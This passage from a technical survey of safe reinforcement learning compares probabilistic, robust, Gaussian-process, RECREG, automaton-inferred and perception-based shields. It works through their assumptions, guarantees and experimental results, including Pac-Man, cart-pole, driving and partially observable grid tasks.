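| Media streaming | using the fast download more than 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | a randomly changing danger level rising above 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | stepping on a bomb | 0.5 |
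| Colour bomb grid, longer rule | stepping on a bomb without reaching a medic within ten steps and staying there for a second step | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | meeting the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pac-Man, slippery | meeting the ghost | 0.5 |

In media streaming, the agent manages a buffer of 20 data packets. A packet leaves with probability 0.7 per step, and a new one arrives with probability 0.9 under the fast action or 0.1 under the slow one. The agent loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. The grid world has 15 by 15 cells, and a move goes wrong with probability 0.1. The Pac-Man maze has 28 free cells and one ghost. Leaving out the coins, which can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ ways, reduces the safety model to 4,624 states.

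They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another used the observed frequencies as point estimates. The other two were robust, one with a known graph and one with only a known minimum probability. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, at an overall confidence of 95%, and the results were averaged over three random seeds.

With few samples, the robust shields sometimes couldn't be built, for instance in slippery Pac-Man, because the probability ranges were too wide for any policy to meet the safety threshold. The shields that could be built always met the threshold, but at first they were much safer than required and earned little reward. As the samples increased, their reward approached that of the shield with the true probabilities.

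The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small to moderate samples it frequently violated the threshold. With ten samples, an outcome of probability 0.05 fails to appear 60% of the time, and the shield then treats it as impossible. Overestimating one action's risk doesn't make up for underestimating another's, because the shield blocks the first action but still lets the agent take the second as often as that increases its reward.

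The experiments are a coarse test of the safety guarantee. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so an agent that was safe in only 90% of episodes would still have a 21% chance of completing all 15 safely, and 15 episodes can't distinguish a safety probability of 0.99 from 0.95. The first media streaming task is also an easy case. The agent's own choices determine how often it uses the fast download, so once the graph is known, no uncertain probability can affect safety. The near-optimality theorem doesn't cover the alternative version, because the shield there ignores the buffer, which changes at random.

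### Sampling the dangerous states

The guarantee applies only once the shield exists, and before that the program samples every action in every state, including the unsafe ones. Learning how often a robot next to a bomb slips onto it requires placing the robot there and moving it thousands of times. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this in a simulator that can start from any state. With a real robot, the sampling would cause the accidents the shield is supposed to prevent. The sampling also takes a lot of data. At 20,000 samples, the small Pac-Man maze requires about 92 million simulated moves for each available action, whereas the agent in the larger Pac-Man maze of 2025 trained for 500,000 steps.

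With a simulator, the conformance problem becomes whether the simulator matches the real environment. The intervals cover the simulator's probabilities, so if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the 95% confidence doesn't apply to the real robot. The 2025 paper also mentions collecting the data with a policy already known to be safe, even if it sometimes explores at random. That avoids violations but requires a safe policy before the shield exists.

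*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of recorded data. It builds intervals with a union bound in the same way and computes the shield for the worst case within them. This avoids new accidents during data collection, but no one can collect more samples where the intervals are wide. If the recorded behavior avoided dangerous states, the intervals will be widest in those states.

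Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that collecting data first ignores safety during collection. Their agent knows the transition graph but has no simulator that can start from any state. It begins with a very cautious shield, learns probabilities from its own experience, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

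Brorholt and colleagues found that a robust shield can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks actions with too little data as well as actions known to be risky. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks the action, the agent never tries it, and the range never narrows. An optimistic shield would use the 10% and allow the action. They kept the robust shield as their default but let the agent bypass it and take a random action 5% of the time. This provides the missing data but gives up any hard guarantee during training.

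Their shield also doesn't track past risks, so it can't limit the total. It allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. In a task where two aircraft must keep their distance, the final policy broke the rule in 8.3% of episodes on average, partly because the shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, since less explored routes looked worse.

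In other tasks the benefit was large. On average over 100 repetitions, final policies trained without a shield crashed into a gravity well in 99.2% of episodes, and those trained with the adaptive shield in 3.9%. Policies trained with a shield that used the true probabilities crashed in 4.5% of episodes but earned more than twice the reward of those with the adaptive shield (19.9 against 8.3). Brorholt and colleagues also compared several ways of estimating intervals for the probabilities. The only one with a statistical guarantee needed the most data and sometimes never became precise enough to be useful. Their default uses intervals that usually narrow faster but have no guarantee for a finite sample.

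All of these methods estimate probabilities separately for each state and action, by counting. That is feasible for 4,624 states but not for a drone, which never returns to exactly the same position and speed. Continuous systems need models that apply what the agent learns in one state to nearby states, such as the Gaussian processes in the next section.

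## Continuous control with learned dynamics: backup policies and safety estimates

The main method in this section combines a learned model of a robot's motion with the older idea of checking, before every action, that a backup policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards.

### Keeping a way back

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the example of a robot that learns to run as fast as possible without falling over. Its backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the running robot to a stop, and a holding controller then keeps it standing. Before each of the learner's actions, the shield runs a simulation:

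1. Compute the state $x'$ that the learner's action would lead to.
2. From $x'$, simulate the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set, where the holding controller can keep it safe forever, without falling on the way, execute the learner's action. Otherwise, use the backup policy now.

A state is recoverable if the simulated rescue from it succeeds. The safety proof uses induction. The robot starts in the invariant set, where the backup can keep it safe. If the learner's action passes the check, the backup can still rescue the robot from the next state. If the action fails, the robot follows the backup policy, whose success the shield confirmed one step earlier. The learner takes over again as soon as one of its actions passes, so the robot doesn't have to come to a full stop.

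As with the earlier shields, the proof holds for any learner, so the designer only has to prove that the holding controller works inside the invariant set. Even the recovery policy can be an unverified neural network, because the simulation tests it every time. A poor recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable and slows the robot, but doesn't make it less safe.

The method checks one state at a time against the obstacles present, so it does not need to compute a safe region for every possible arrangement of obstacles. The computation per step grows only in proportion to $N$. If the check takes too long, the shield can safely treat it as failed.

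Bastani assumes that the designer knows the robot's equations exactly and that nothing random happens, so a single simulation shows the only possible future. If gusts can push the robot, one successful simulation shows only that the backup policy might rescue it. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances, but according to Goodall's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), it relies on heuristics that invalidate the safety guarantee.

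Another extension simulates many random futures and requires all of them to succeed. By the formula Goodall quotes, the shield would need about 46,000 simulations for every action to show with 99% confidence that a rescue fails at most once in 10,000 times. The simulations would still need a correct model.

### Gaussian processes

Goodall's shield learns the model and calculates the spread of possible futures directly. Its model is a Gaussian process, a method for fitting a function to data. Given a state and an action, it predicts the change in the state over the next step and gives a standard deviation for that prediction.

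The method starts from an assumption about how similar the outputs are at nearby inputs. For two inputs a distance $d$ apart, Goodall uses

$$k(d)=\alpha^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the typical size of the function's variation and $\ell$ is the distance over which it varies. (With several inputs, each has its own $\ell$.) Given past inputs and measured outputs $y$, the prediction at a new input has

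$$
\text{mean } k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance } \alpha^2-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_* .
$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between the past inputs, $k_*$ contains their similarities to the new one, and $\sigma$ is the measurement noise.

With a single, nearly noiseless measurement, the standard deviation is $0.10\,\alpha$ at a distance of $0.1\,\ell$ from the measured point, $0.80\,\alpha$ at $\ell$, and almost exactly $\alpha$ at $3\ell$. The model's uncertainty is therefore small near its data and large elsewhere, so a shield based on it will restrict the learner to regions near the data and let it go further as more data accumulate.

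### One control step

Take a cart that balances a pole and must keep it within 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) of upright. The learner proposes a push to the right. The shield starts from the measured state, with a small uncertainty for sensor noise, and uses the Gaussian process to predict the next state. It then predicts up to $N$ further steps under the backup policy

$$u = u_{\text{eq}}-K_b\,(x-x_{\text{eq}}),$$

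which pushes in proportion to the distance from the balanced state $x_{\text{eq}}$. Here $u_{\text{eq}}$ is the push that holds that state, and $K_b$ is a fixed matrix.

Uncertainty about one state makes the next one more uncertain. The exact distribution soon has no simple formula, so the method approximates it at every step by a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. This gives an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The shield accepts the push if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

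For a limit $b_i$ on a single quantity, this test is

$$\mu_i + z\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}\le b_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the predicted mean, $\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}$ the standard deviation, and $z$ is 3.82 by default. If the model predicts an angle of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the left side is 0.188 and the push passes. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it is 0.226, so the shield uses the backup policy instead. The predicted angle is the same in both cases, but in the second the model knows too little.

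A check with $N=20$ took 1.7 seconds on the cart-pole task, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 sampled futures. Even 1.7 seconds is too slow for a real pole, which can fall in about a second.

### The bound and its assumptions

Goodall's guarantee adds up small risks. If each accepted action carries a risk of at most $\epsilon_t$ that the rescue would fail, the probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is at least

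$$1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t .$$

With $\epsilon_t$ at 1 in 10,000, the bound is 98% for a 200-step episode and 90% for a 1,000-step one. The theorem has several conditions:

- **A backup policy and an invariant set.** The designer supplies both, and episodes have to start inside the set. The designer must also know the range of the disturbances and the amount of sensor noise.
- **Smooth dynamics.** A small change in the state or action may change the next state only by a limited multiple of it.
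- **Calibration.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state is never further from the prediction than a certain multiple of the predicted uncertainty. This generally requires the real function to be about as smooth as $k$ assumes, which is doubtful for a foot hitting the ground.
- **Nearly normal distributions.** The errors from replacing each distribution with a normal one have to be negligible.

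Goodall tested the last condition, normality, on 5,000 sampled futures per task. The distributions looked mostly normal for the cart-pole, but in an obstacle task the test rejected normality at every step from the twelfth on. Even passing the test is weak evidence for a 1-in-10,000 tolerance, because 5,000 samples contain on average less than one event that rare.

Goodall also sizes the ellipsoids with a $z$ from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which is right for a single limit at a single step. But with four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.6% of the probability, and each check uses many ellipsoids. The 98% bound would need to allow for this.

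The experiments also rely on more knowledge of the dynamics than the method's description suggests. Although the learner isn't given the environment's equations, Goodall used them to compute the backup policy in most tasks and, for the cart-pole and the mountain car, also the invariant set.

### Results

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks with five runs each. In the mountain-car task, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without hitting a wall on the other side. In the obstacle tasks, a point moves across a plane, and in the road tasks it must keep to a speed limit.

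The comparison included Bastani's shield, a later extension of it, and the two soft-constraint methods from the media streaming section. The two older shields had the exact equations and ran in an environment without disturbances. The soft-constraint methods had no equations or backup policy. The table gives average returns at the end of training, with the probability of a safe episode in brackets for the soft-constraint methods. All three shields had a safety probability of 1.000 in every task.

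| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Bastani's shield | Its extension | Constrained policy optimisation | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (1.000) | 188 (0.910) |
| Balance it and move | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (0.980) | 171 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
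| Road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The learned model performed only slightly worse than exact equations, although some differences are within the error margins. Strict safety reduced reward most when the agent had to move the cart while balancing the pole, where the unsafe methods got several times as much reward.

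These figures describe the end of training. Early on, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, the shielded agent violated the constraints. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the first part of training, when the model has the least data. The learner trains inside the Gaussian-process model, where crashes do no harm, and it needed less than a tenth as much experience on the cart-pole as the soft-constraint methods. At the end of training, its policy was still unsafe without the shield.

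The perfect score on the hopping robot is misleading because the shield overrode the learner at every step. The return of 1,000 is what the robot earns for staying upright for 1,000 steps without moving forward. The invariant set was so small that almost every state looked unrecoverable. Goodall also estimated that set from 256 simulated runs for each candidate size instead of proving it invariant. Even if none of the 256 runs failed, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

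Gaussian processes become computationally demanding as data and dimensions grow. Goodall expects difficulties above about 20 state variables and proposes future work on removing the need for a ready-made backup policy.

### RECREG: an exact model, a learned one or none

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train the backup policy too. Their agent learns a task policy that seeks reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. The rule can be any that a finite automaton can monitor, like the tank's valve rule. At step $t$, the shield allows an action if

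$$\Pr(\text{violation}\mid \text{take the action, then follow the backup policy}) < \epsilon_t ,$$

and the $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most the safety threshold $\epsilon$. If the shield can evaluate this probability correctly, the same sum as before limits the total risk. (Strictly, any risk the backup policy takes before the first approved action has to fit into $\epsilon$ as well.)

Recovery RL, an earlier method, estimated the risk of an action as if the learner and the shield would continue together afterward. RECREG estimates the risk as if the backup policy would take over, so it can allow more actions. Blocked actions have a value of zero in the learner's estimates, which stops the learner from proposing them repeatedly.

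RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the probability:

- **Exact.** The designer supplies all transition probabilities, and a model checker computes the risks before training. The guarantee holds from the first step.
- **Model-based.** The agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The guarantee holds with high confidence, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
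- **Model-free.** The agent estimates the risk itself, by a form of Q-learning, without a model. The guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged. The proof allows the shield to be wrong for a finite but unknown time before that.

The last two modes also assume that any action that is too risky in the long run is already too risky over the next $H^*$ steps, where $H^*$ is known. This assumption suits a car, which will crash soon if it is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, but not a machine that wears out slowly.

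The required number of visits can be very large. The smallest test environment has 20 states, two actions and 40 steps per episode. With a threshold of 0.04 spread evenly over the steps and $H^*=5$, the formula in the proof requires about a billion visits to every state–action pair at 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli trained their agents on far less, so the proof does not cover their experimental results.

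The model-free proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, but the shield, like that of Brorholt and colleagues, can block actions the agent has not yet learned about.

The table shows the average return and the share of safe episodes near the end of training, over ten runs for the learned modes.

| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
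| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −22.9 (0.985) | −21.7 (0.961) |
| Slippery bridge | 0.95 | 1.00 (1.000) | 1.00 (0.998) | 1.00 (0.998) |
| Colour bomb grid, longer rule | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 23.2 (0.996) | 26.5 (0.979) |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.063 (0.984) | 0.912 (0.894) |

In the exact mode, only one result falls short of the safety threshold, and the gap is within the margin of error. The lack of a model did the most harm in Pac-Man, the largest environment here. The model-based agent was nearly safe enough but almost never finished the task, while the model-free agent usually finished but broke the rule in about one episode in ten. Whether the model-free agent was safe enough in the colour bomb grid depends on which threshold applies, since the environment's description gives 0.975 instead of 0.99.

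In the exact mode, RECREG also achieved higher reward than the budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in all four of these tasks. The budget shield can allow more policies in theory, but learning to divide the budget gets harder as the number of actions and next states grows.

### Imagined futures in a learned simulator

Counting visits is impossible when the state is a screen image. Approximate model-based shielding handles such tasks with a world model. This neural network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state. *RECREG* also includes a version of this. Before an action, the shield uses the network to simulate 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps under the backup policy. If more than 1% of them contain a violation, the backup policy takes over. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic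 Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) applies the approach to continuous environments.

In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The unshielded agent had a violation rate of 17.9 per 10,000. Approximate model-based shielding lowered it to 2.0 and RECREG lowered it to 2.5, both without reducing reward. In a navigation task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the two methods lowered the rate from 0.056 to 0.004 and 0.005 respectively, but reward fell by about a quarter.

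The probabilistic guarantee carries over only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, and nobody has proved that they are. Heck and colleagues likewise say that combining their own shields with learned models is provably safe only with a formal guarantee on the model's accuracy. With the settings used in Seaquest, the bound would also be meaningless, because a tolerance of 1% per step adds up to more than 100% after 100 steps, and an episode can last 27,000 steps.

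### Inferring an automaton from experience

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start with a safety rule but no model of the environment. Their program arranges the agent's experience as a tree of action sequences and outcomes. It then merges points that seem to behave alike, which turns the tree into a finite automaton. It computes a shield from this automaton by solving a safety game, as for the tank, and keeps updating the shield during training.

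Merging situations lets the shield block actions the agent has not yet tried. If opening the valve too soon broke the rule at 40 litres, and the program has merged that situation with one at 60 litres, the shield also blocks opening it too soon at 60 litres. A wrong merge can block harmless actions, so Waga and colleagues allow a merge only when the two situations share a long enough sequence with matching outcomes.

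Waga and colleagues count actions with no known outcome as safe. The classical construction would forbid these actions because the model contains no safe result for them, and the agent could then never explore. Counting them as safe lets the first violation of each kind happen, and the shield is then meant to prevent the next one.

The dynamic shield had fewer training episodes with violations in all seven tasks than either unshielded learning or safe padding, a method that keeps the agent away from states where some action might be unsafe. In a car-racing task, it had 77% fewer than unshielded learning. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final policies were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield. The proof shows only that the shield blocks every unsafe action in the limit, if the agent eventually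 explores every action the shield allows, in long enough episodes. It also assumes that the system behaves deterministically once the program has observed the environment's moves.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

As the designer supplies less, the guarantee becomes weaker or starts later:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani's shield | exact deterministic equations and a verified holding controller | no violations, from the first step |
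| RECREG, exact | all transition probabilities | a limit on risk, from the first step |
| Gaussian-process shield | backup policy, invariant set, disturbance range and smoothness | a limit on risk, with high confidence, once the model is calibrated |
| RECREG, model-based | a horizon within which danger shows | a limit on risk, with high confidence, after enough visits everywhere |
| RECREG, model-free | the same horizon | a limit on risk, at convergence |
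| Automata inference | deterministic behaviour with observable environment moves | no violations, in the limit |

No algorithm can guarantee safety from the first step without prior knowledge. Suppose an agent has $m$ possible actions and no information about what they do. However it chooses its first action, at least one action has a probability of $1/m$ or more. The agent cannot rule out an environment in which that action breaks the rule immediately and every other action is always harmless. In that environment, it violates the rule on its first step with probability at least $1/m$, even though a safe policy exists. With two valve settings, that probability is at least 50%.

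A shield can't avoid this problem by blocking every untried action, because at the start all actions are untried. Waiting is also an action, and a drone that waits with its motors off falls. The same problem can recur in every state the agent enters for the first time, so the agent may violate safety more than once.

A known limit on how quickly an action's effect grows can show that an untried action is safe. Suppose a robot stands 50 centimetres from a ledge, and a push of strength 1 moves it 10 centimetres towards it. If each extra unit of strength adds at most 10 centimetres, a push of strength 4 moves the robot at most 40 centimetres, so it does not reach the ledge. But this limit has to come from outside the data. The robot's feet might lose their grip at strength 3 and let it slide over the ledge, and testing weaker pushes would not reveal that danger.

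## Camera images and hidden states: when the shield cannot read the state

Every shield so far receives the numbers its proof is about, such as a water level, the gap between two cars or the position of a ghost. In most of the experiments, these numbers come straight from the simulator's memory. A real car has camera images instead, and a robot's sensors may cover only part of the room. A program has to turn these readings into a state, or a set of possible states, before the shield can check an action, so the safety proof also depends on that program.

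### From an image to the allowed actions

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, put an object detector between the camera and a monitor like those Fulton and Platzer derived from machine-checked proofs. The detector is a neural network that locates objects in an image, and it needs to find only those that matter for safety. The learner still receives the whole image, so it can learn to collect things the detector ignores.

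Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and chooses an acceleration ten times a second. One step works like this:

1. For each point of the image and each kind of object, the detector estimates the probability that an object of that kind has its centre there.
2. The program keeps the points where this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring point has a higher one. These form a list of objects with positions.
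3. The monitor inserts the listed positions into a formula from the proof and tests the learner's proposed action.
4. If the action passes, the car executes it. Otherwise, the program picks at random among the actions that pass.

The simplest formula of Hunt and colleagues covers motion along a straight line. Let $d$ be the measured gap, $v$ the speed, $B$ the braking rate, $T$ the length of a control cycle and $\epsilon$ the largest possible error in the measured gap. An acceleration $a$ then passes if

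$$2B(d-\epsilon) \;>\; v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2vT).$$

This means the car can still stop before the obstacle after $T$ seconds at acceleration $a$, even if the gap is $\epsilon$ shorter than measured. At 10 m/s, with $B=5$ m/s², $T=0.1$ seconds and $\epsilon=1$ metre, accelerating at 2 m/s² requires a measured gap of more than 12.4 metres. Holding the speed requires 12 metres, and full braking requires 11 metres. At 12.2 metres, the car may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate at 2 m/s².

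Hunt and colleagues prove that every state along a run is safe if four assumptions hold. The new one is that the detector places every safety-relevant object within $\epsilon$ of its true position and the designer knows the largest possible number of such objects. The three familiar ones are that the run starts safely and always leaves at least one safe action, that the model of the physics covers everything the environment does, and that the model of the controller covers everything the agent does. The theorem strictly covers only the *detected* positions, which it shows obey the rule. The true positions obey it only because the rule includes the margin $\epsilon$.

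They tested the method with PPO in four simple simulated environments. In the first, the agent collects X's on a grid and avoids O's. The others are cruise control, finding a goal among obstacles, and cleaning up messes. In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns rewards for cleaning them up, so it has an incentive to break the rule against hitting obstacles. The table shows medians of at least four runs.

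| Environment | Plain PPO: reward | Plain PPO: unsafe actions | Shielded: reward | Shielded: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's and O's | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Messes | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

The shield nearly doubled the reward in cruise control and barely reduced it in the other tasks. Neither agent learned to do the last two tasks well. The objects were also easy to detect. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on images they made by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background, and the test environments looked much like those images and varied far less than street scenes do.

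### What a missed object does

The margin $\epsilon$ covers small errors in an object's position, but no margin, however large, covers an object missing from the list. If the detector gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.4 and that is too low for the pedestrian to be listed, the monitor has no position to check and approves any acceleration. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but that is hard to accept when the assumptions require a detector that never misses an object.

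Suppose a car's camera takes ten frames a second, always with an obstacle in view, and the detector misses the obstacle in one frame in 10,000, independently each time. Over an hour, or 36,000 frames, the detector would miss the obstacle 3.6 times on average, so the theorem's assumption would fail about every 17 minutes.

A single miss does not always cause a crash. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the next frame comes in plenty of time. Even the car at 12.2 metres may be able to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during one missed frame, it is then 11.2 metres from the obstacle, moving at 10.2 m/s, and needs 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor adds a metre for measurement error, so it no longer approves any action, even braking. But if the measured distance was right and the car brakes anyway, it stops 80 centimetres from the obstacle.

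Misses in successive frames are probably not independent, because the frames show nearly the same scene. If low sun or an unusual pose hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next, a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, two in a row would happen only about once in 2,800 hours. But the same average of 3.6 misses an hour could also come from one run of 36 missed frames every ten hours. At 10 m/s, the car would drive 36 metres during that run.

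Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, acknowledge that an early version of this method doesn't ensure that the vision system is robust. They suggest that specifications for vision should cover behavior over time as well as single images, for example by requiring object permanence, which means that an object that was there a moment ago still exists. A tracker that keeps objects on the list for a while after their last detection would cover isolated misses, but not objects that the detector has never found.

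### Sets of possible states

A sensor reading can also be correct but incomplete. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields for POMDPs from the belief support, the set of all states the agent might be in, given what it has done and observed. If the set is $B$, the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, the new set is

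$$B'=\{\,s' : P(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(z\mid s')>0\,\},$$

where $O(z\mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. The update keeps each state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation. It uses only which transitions and observations are possible, not how likely they are.

Suppose a robot is in cell 2 or cell 3 of a corridor, and a move to the right takes it one or two cells. After the move, it could be in cell 3, 4 or 5. If it then observes a mark that exists only in cells 4 and 7, it must be in cell 4. But if cell 5 contains a pit, the shield blocks the move even if the robot is almost certainly in cell 2, because the move might be fatal from cell 3.

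Even if every state in the set has a safe action, there may be no single action that is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot in the dark is at one of two crossings and can't tell which. At one, only turning left is safe, and at the other, only turning right. If the robot could see, it could choose the safe turn, but in the dark neither turn is safe for both crossings. The shield therefore has to keep the agent out of such sets from the beginning, just as the tank's shield avoids states from which it is too late to act.

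The number of possible sets grows so fast that a single shield can take too long to compute. The joined shields from the water tank section, which Carr and colleagues introduced in 2025, cut the computation for a 10-by-10 grid with traps from 598 seconds to 55. For a 20-by-20 grid, computing the single shield timed out, while the joined one took 27 minutes.

The partial model must include every transition that can happen. The shields in the 2023 experiments also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it can't reach its goal, and this requires an exact list of transitions. If the model contains a door where there is a wall, a dead end may look like a way through. The shield also depends on knowing which cells can produce each observation. If cell 5 sometimes produces the mark as well, removing that cell from the set may lead the shield to approve a fatal move.

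### Faster learning, and agents that get nowhere

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid tasks with several learning algorithms. The table shows the number of violations in 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, for agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm. Each episode could have at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
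|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The last two rows bear on how agents behave once the shield is removed, which the quadrotor benchmark left open. Agents that lost the shield suddenly did badly. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acted fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agents received occasional penalties while they still had some protection. These agents ended up far safer than agents that had never had a shield, but no proof guarantees their safety.

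The shield also sped up learning in several tasks. In one, a robot must find an exit among traps, and it observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. Moving at random, an unshielded robot crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47, so the learner received useful rewards from early on. Giving the learner the belief support as an extra input also helped. Without it, the shielded agent took about 2,000 episodes to learn this task. The extra input did not prevent violations without the shield.

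Keeping the agent safe doesn't guarantee that it makes progress. In the Evade task, the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot moves around, mostly out of view. The agent can scan the room instead of moving, which narrows down where the robot might be. A random policy reached the door in 8% of episodes with a shield, compared with about 1% without one. The shield seldom blocked an action, and the agent learned hardly any faster with it.

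In another task, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the moving robots couldn't reach. It earned −100 on average, while the best policy earns 991. A shield would not correct this, because waiting in a safe corner breaks no safety rule. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent eventually reaches its goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action. But the proof does not limit the number of steps this takes, and their episodes ended after 100 steps.

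### Delayed observations

An observation may be complete and correct but out of date, because cameras, networks and computers add delay. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for a worst-case delay of a given number of steps. The last observed state, the actions taken since then and the environment's possible moves determine which states the system may be in now, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

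In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' driving example, a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction per half-second step. If the observation is three steps old, the pedestrian may be three metres closer than the car's sensors indicate, so the shield brakes earlier. The cars in the simulator never violated the rule, but the pedestrian model sometimes reached states with no allowed action, which they attribute to rounding in the model.

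Delayed readings make the shield slower to compute and more restrictive. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. In a grid world where a robot collected treasure while a child chased it, the same delay lowered the robot's score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the shield's interventions from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. If a reading arrives later than the assumed worst case, the true state may lie outside the set of states the shield considers possible, and the safety proof no longer applies.

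### Statistical bounds on perception error

Belief supports work poorly with camera images. A neural network may occasionally mistake almost any state for almost any other, so each output rules out very little and the set of possible states stays large. Recent work tries to measure how often such mistakes happen.

One way is conformal prediction, which adjusts a trained network's output until its error rate on fresh labelled examples is low enough. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to object detectors. Among other things, they lower the detector's confidence threshold, which results in fewer missed objects and more false ones. If an image counts as an error whenever the detector misses something in it, the basic rule is to lower the threshold until the number of errors $k$ on $n$ images satisfies

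$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The expected error rate on a new image is then at most $\alpha$. For a bound of 1%, 999 images with nine errors are enough. For a bound of one in 10,000, the designer needs at least 9,999 images with no errors. This assumes that all the images, including the new one, are independent and come from the same distribution. Successive video frames do not meet this assumption. The long run of misses in the example above can also still occur, because the bound covers only the average rate.

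*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in a shield for an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway by camera. The network outputs a set of possible positions and headings that contains the true pair with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the shield allows only actions that are safe for the entire set. In simulations, raising that probability reduced failures but made the sets larger, so the aircraft more often got "stuck" with no allowed action.

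The chosen probability holds only for images like those in the calibration data, and the policy affects which images the camera takes. Suppose the sets contain the true state 99.5% of the time near the centreline but only 90% near the edge. If 95% of the calibration images come from near the centreline and the rest from near the edge, the sets contain the true state 99% of the time on average. If the agent then spends half its time near the edge, that figure falls to about 95%. Scarbro and colleagues recognise the problem and leave a safety proof for their shield to future work.

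In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by counting errors separately for each true state. The network's error rate on images taken near the edge doesn't depend on how often the agent goes there. They compute Clopper–Pearson intervals from the counts, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did for transition probabilities, which Scarbro and Mangal assume are known exactly. The shield then tracks a range of probabilities for each state instead of just a set of possible states, and allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least $\beta$ throughout that range.

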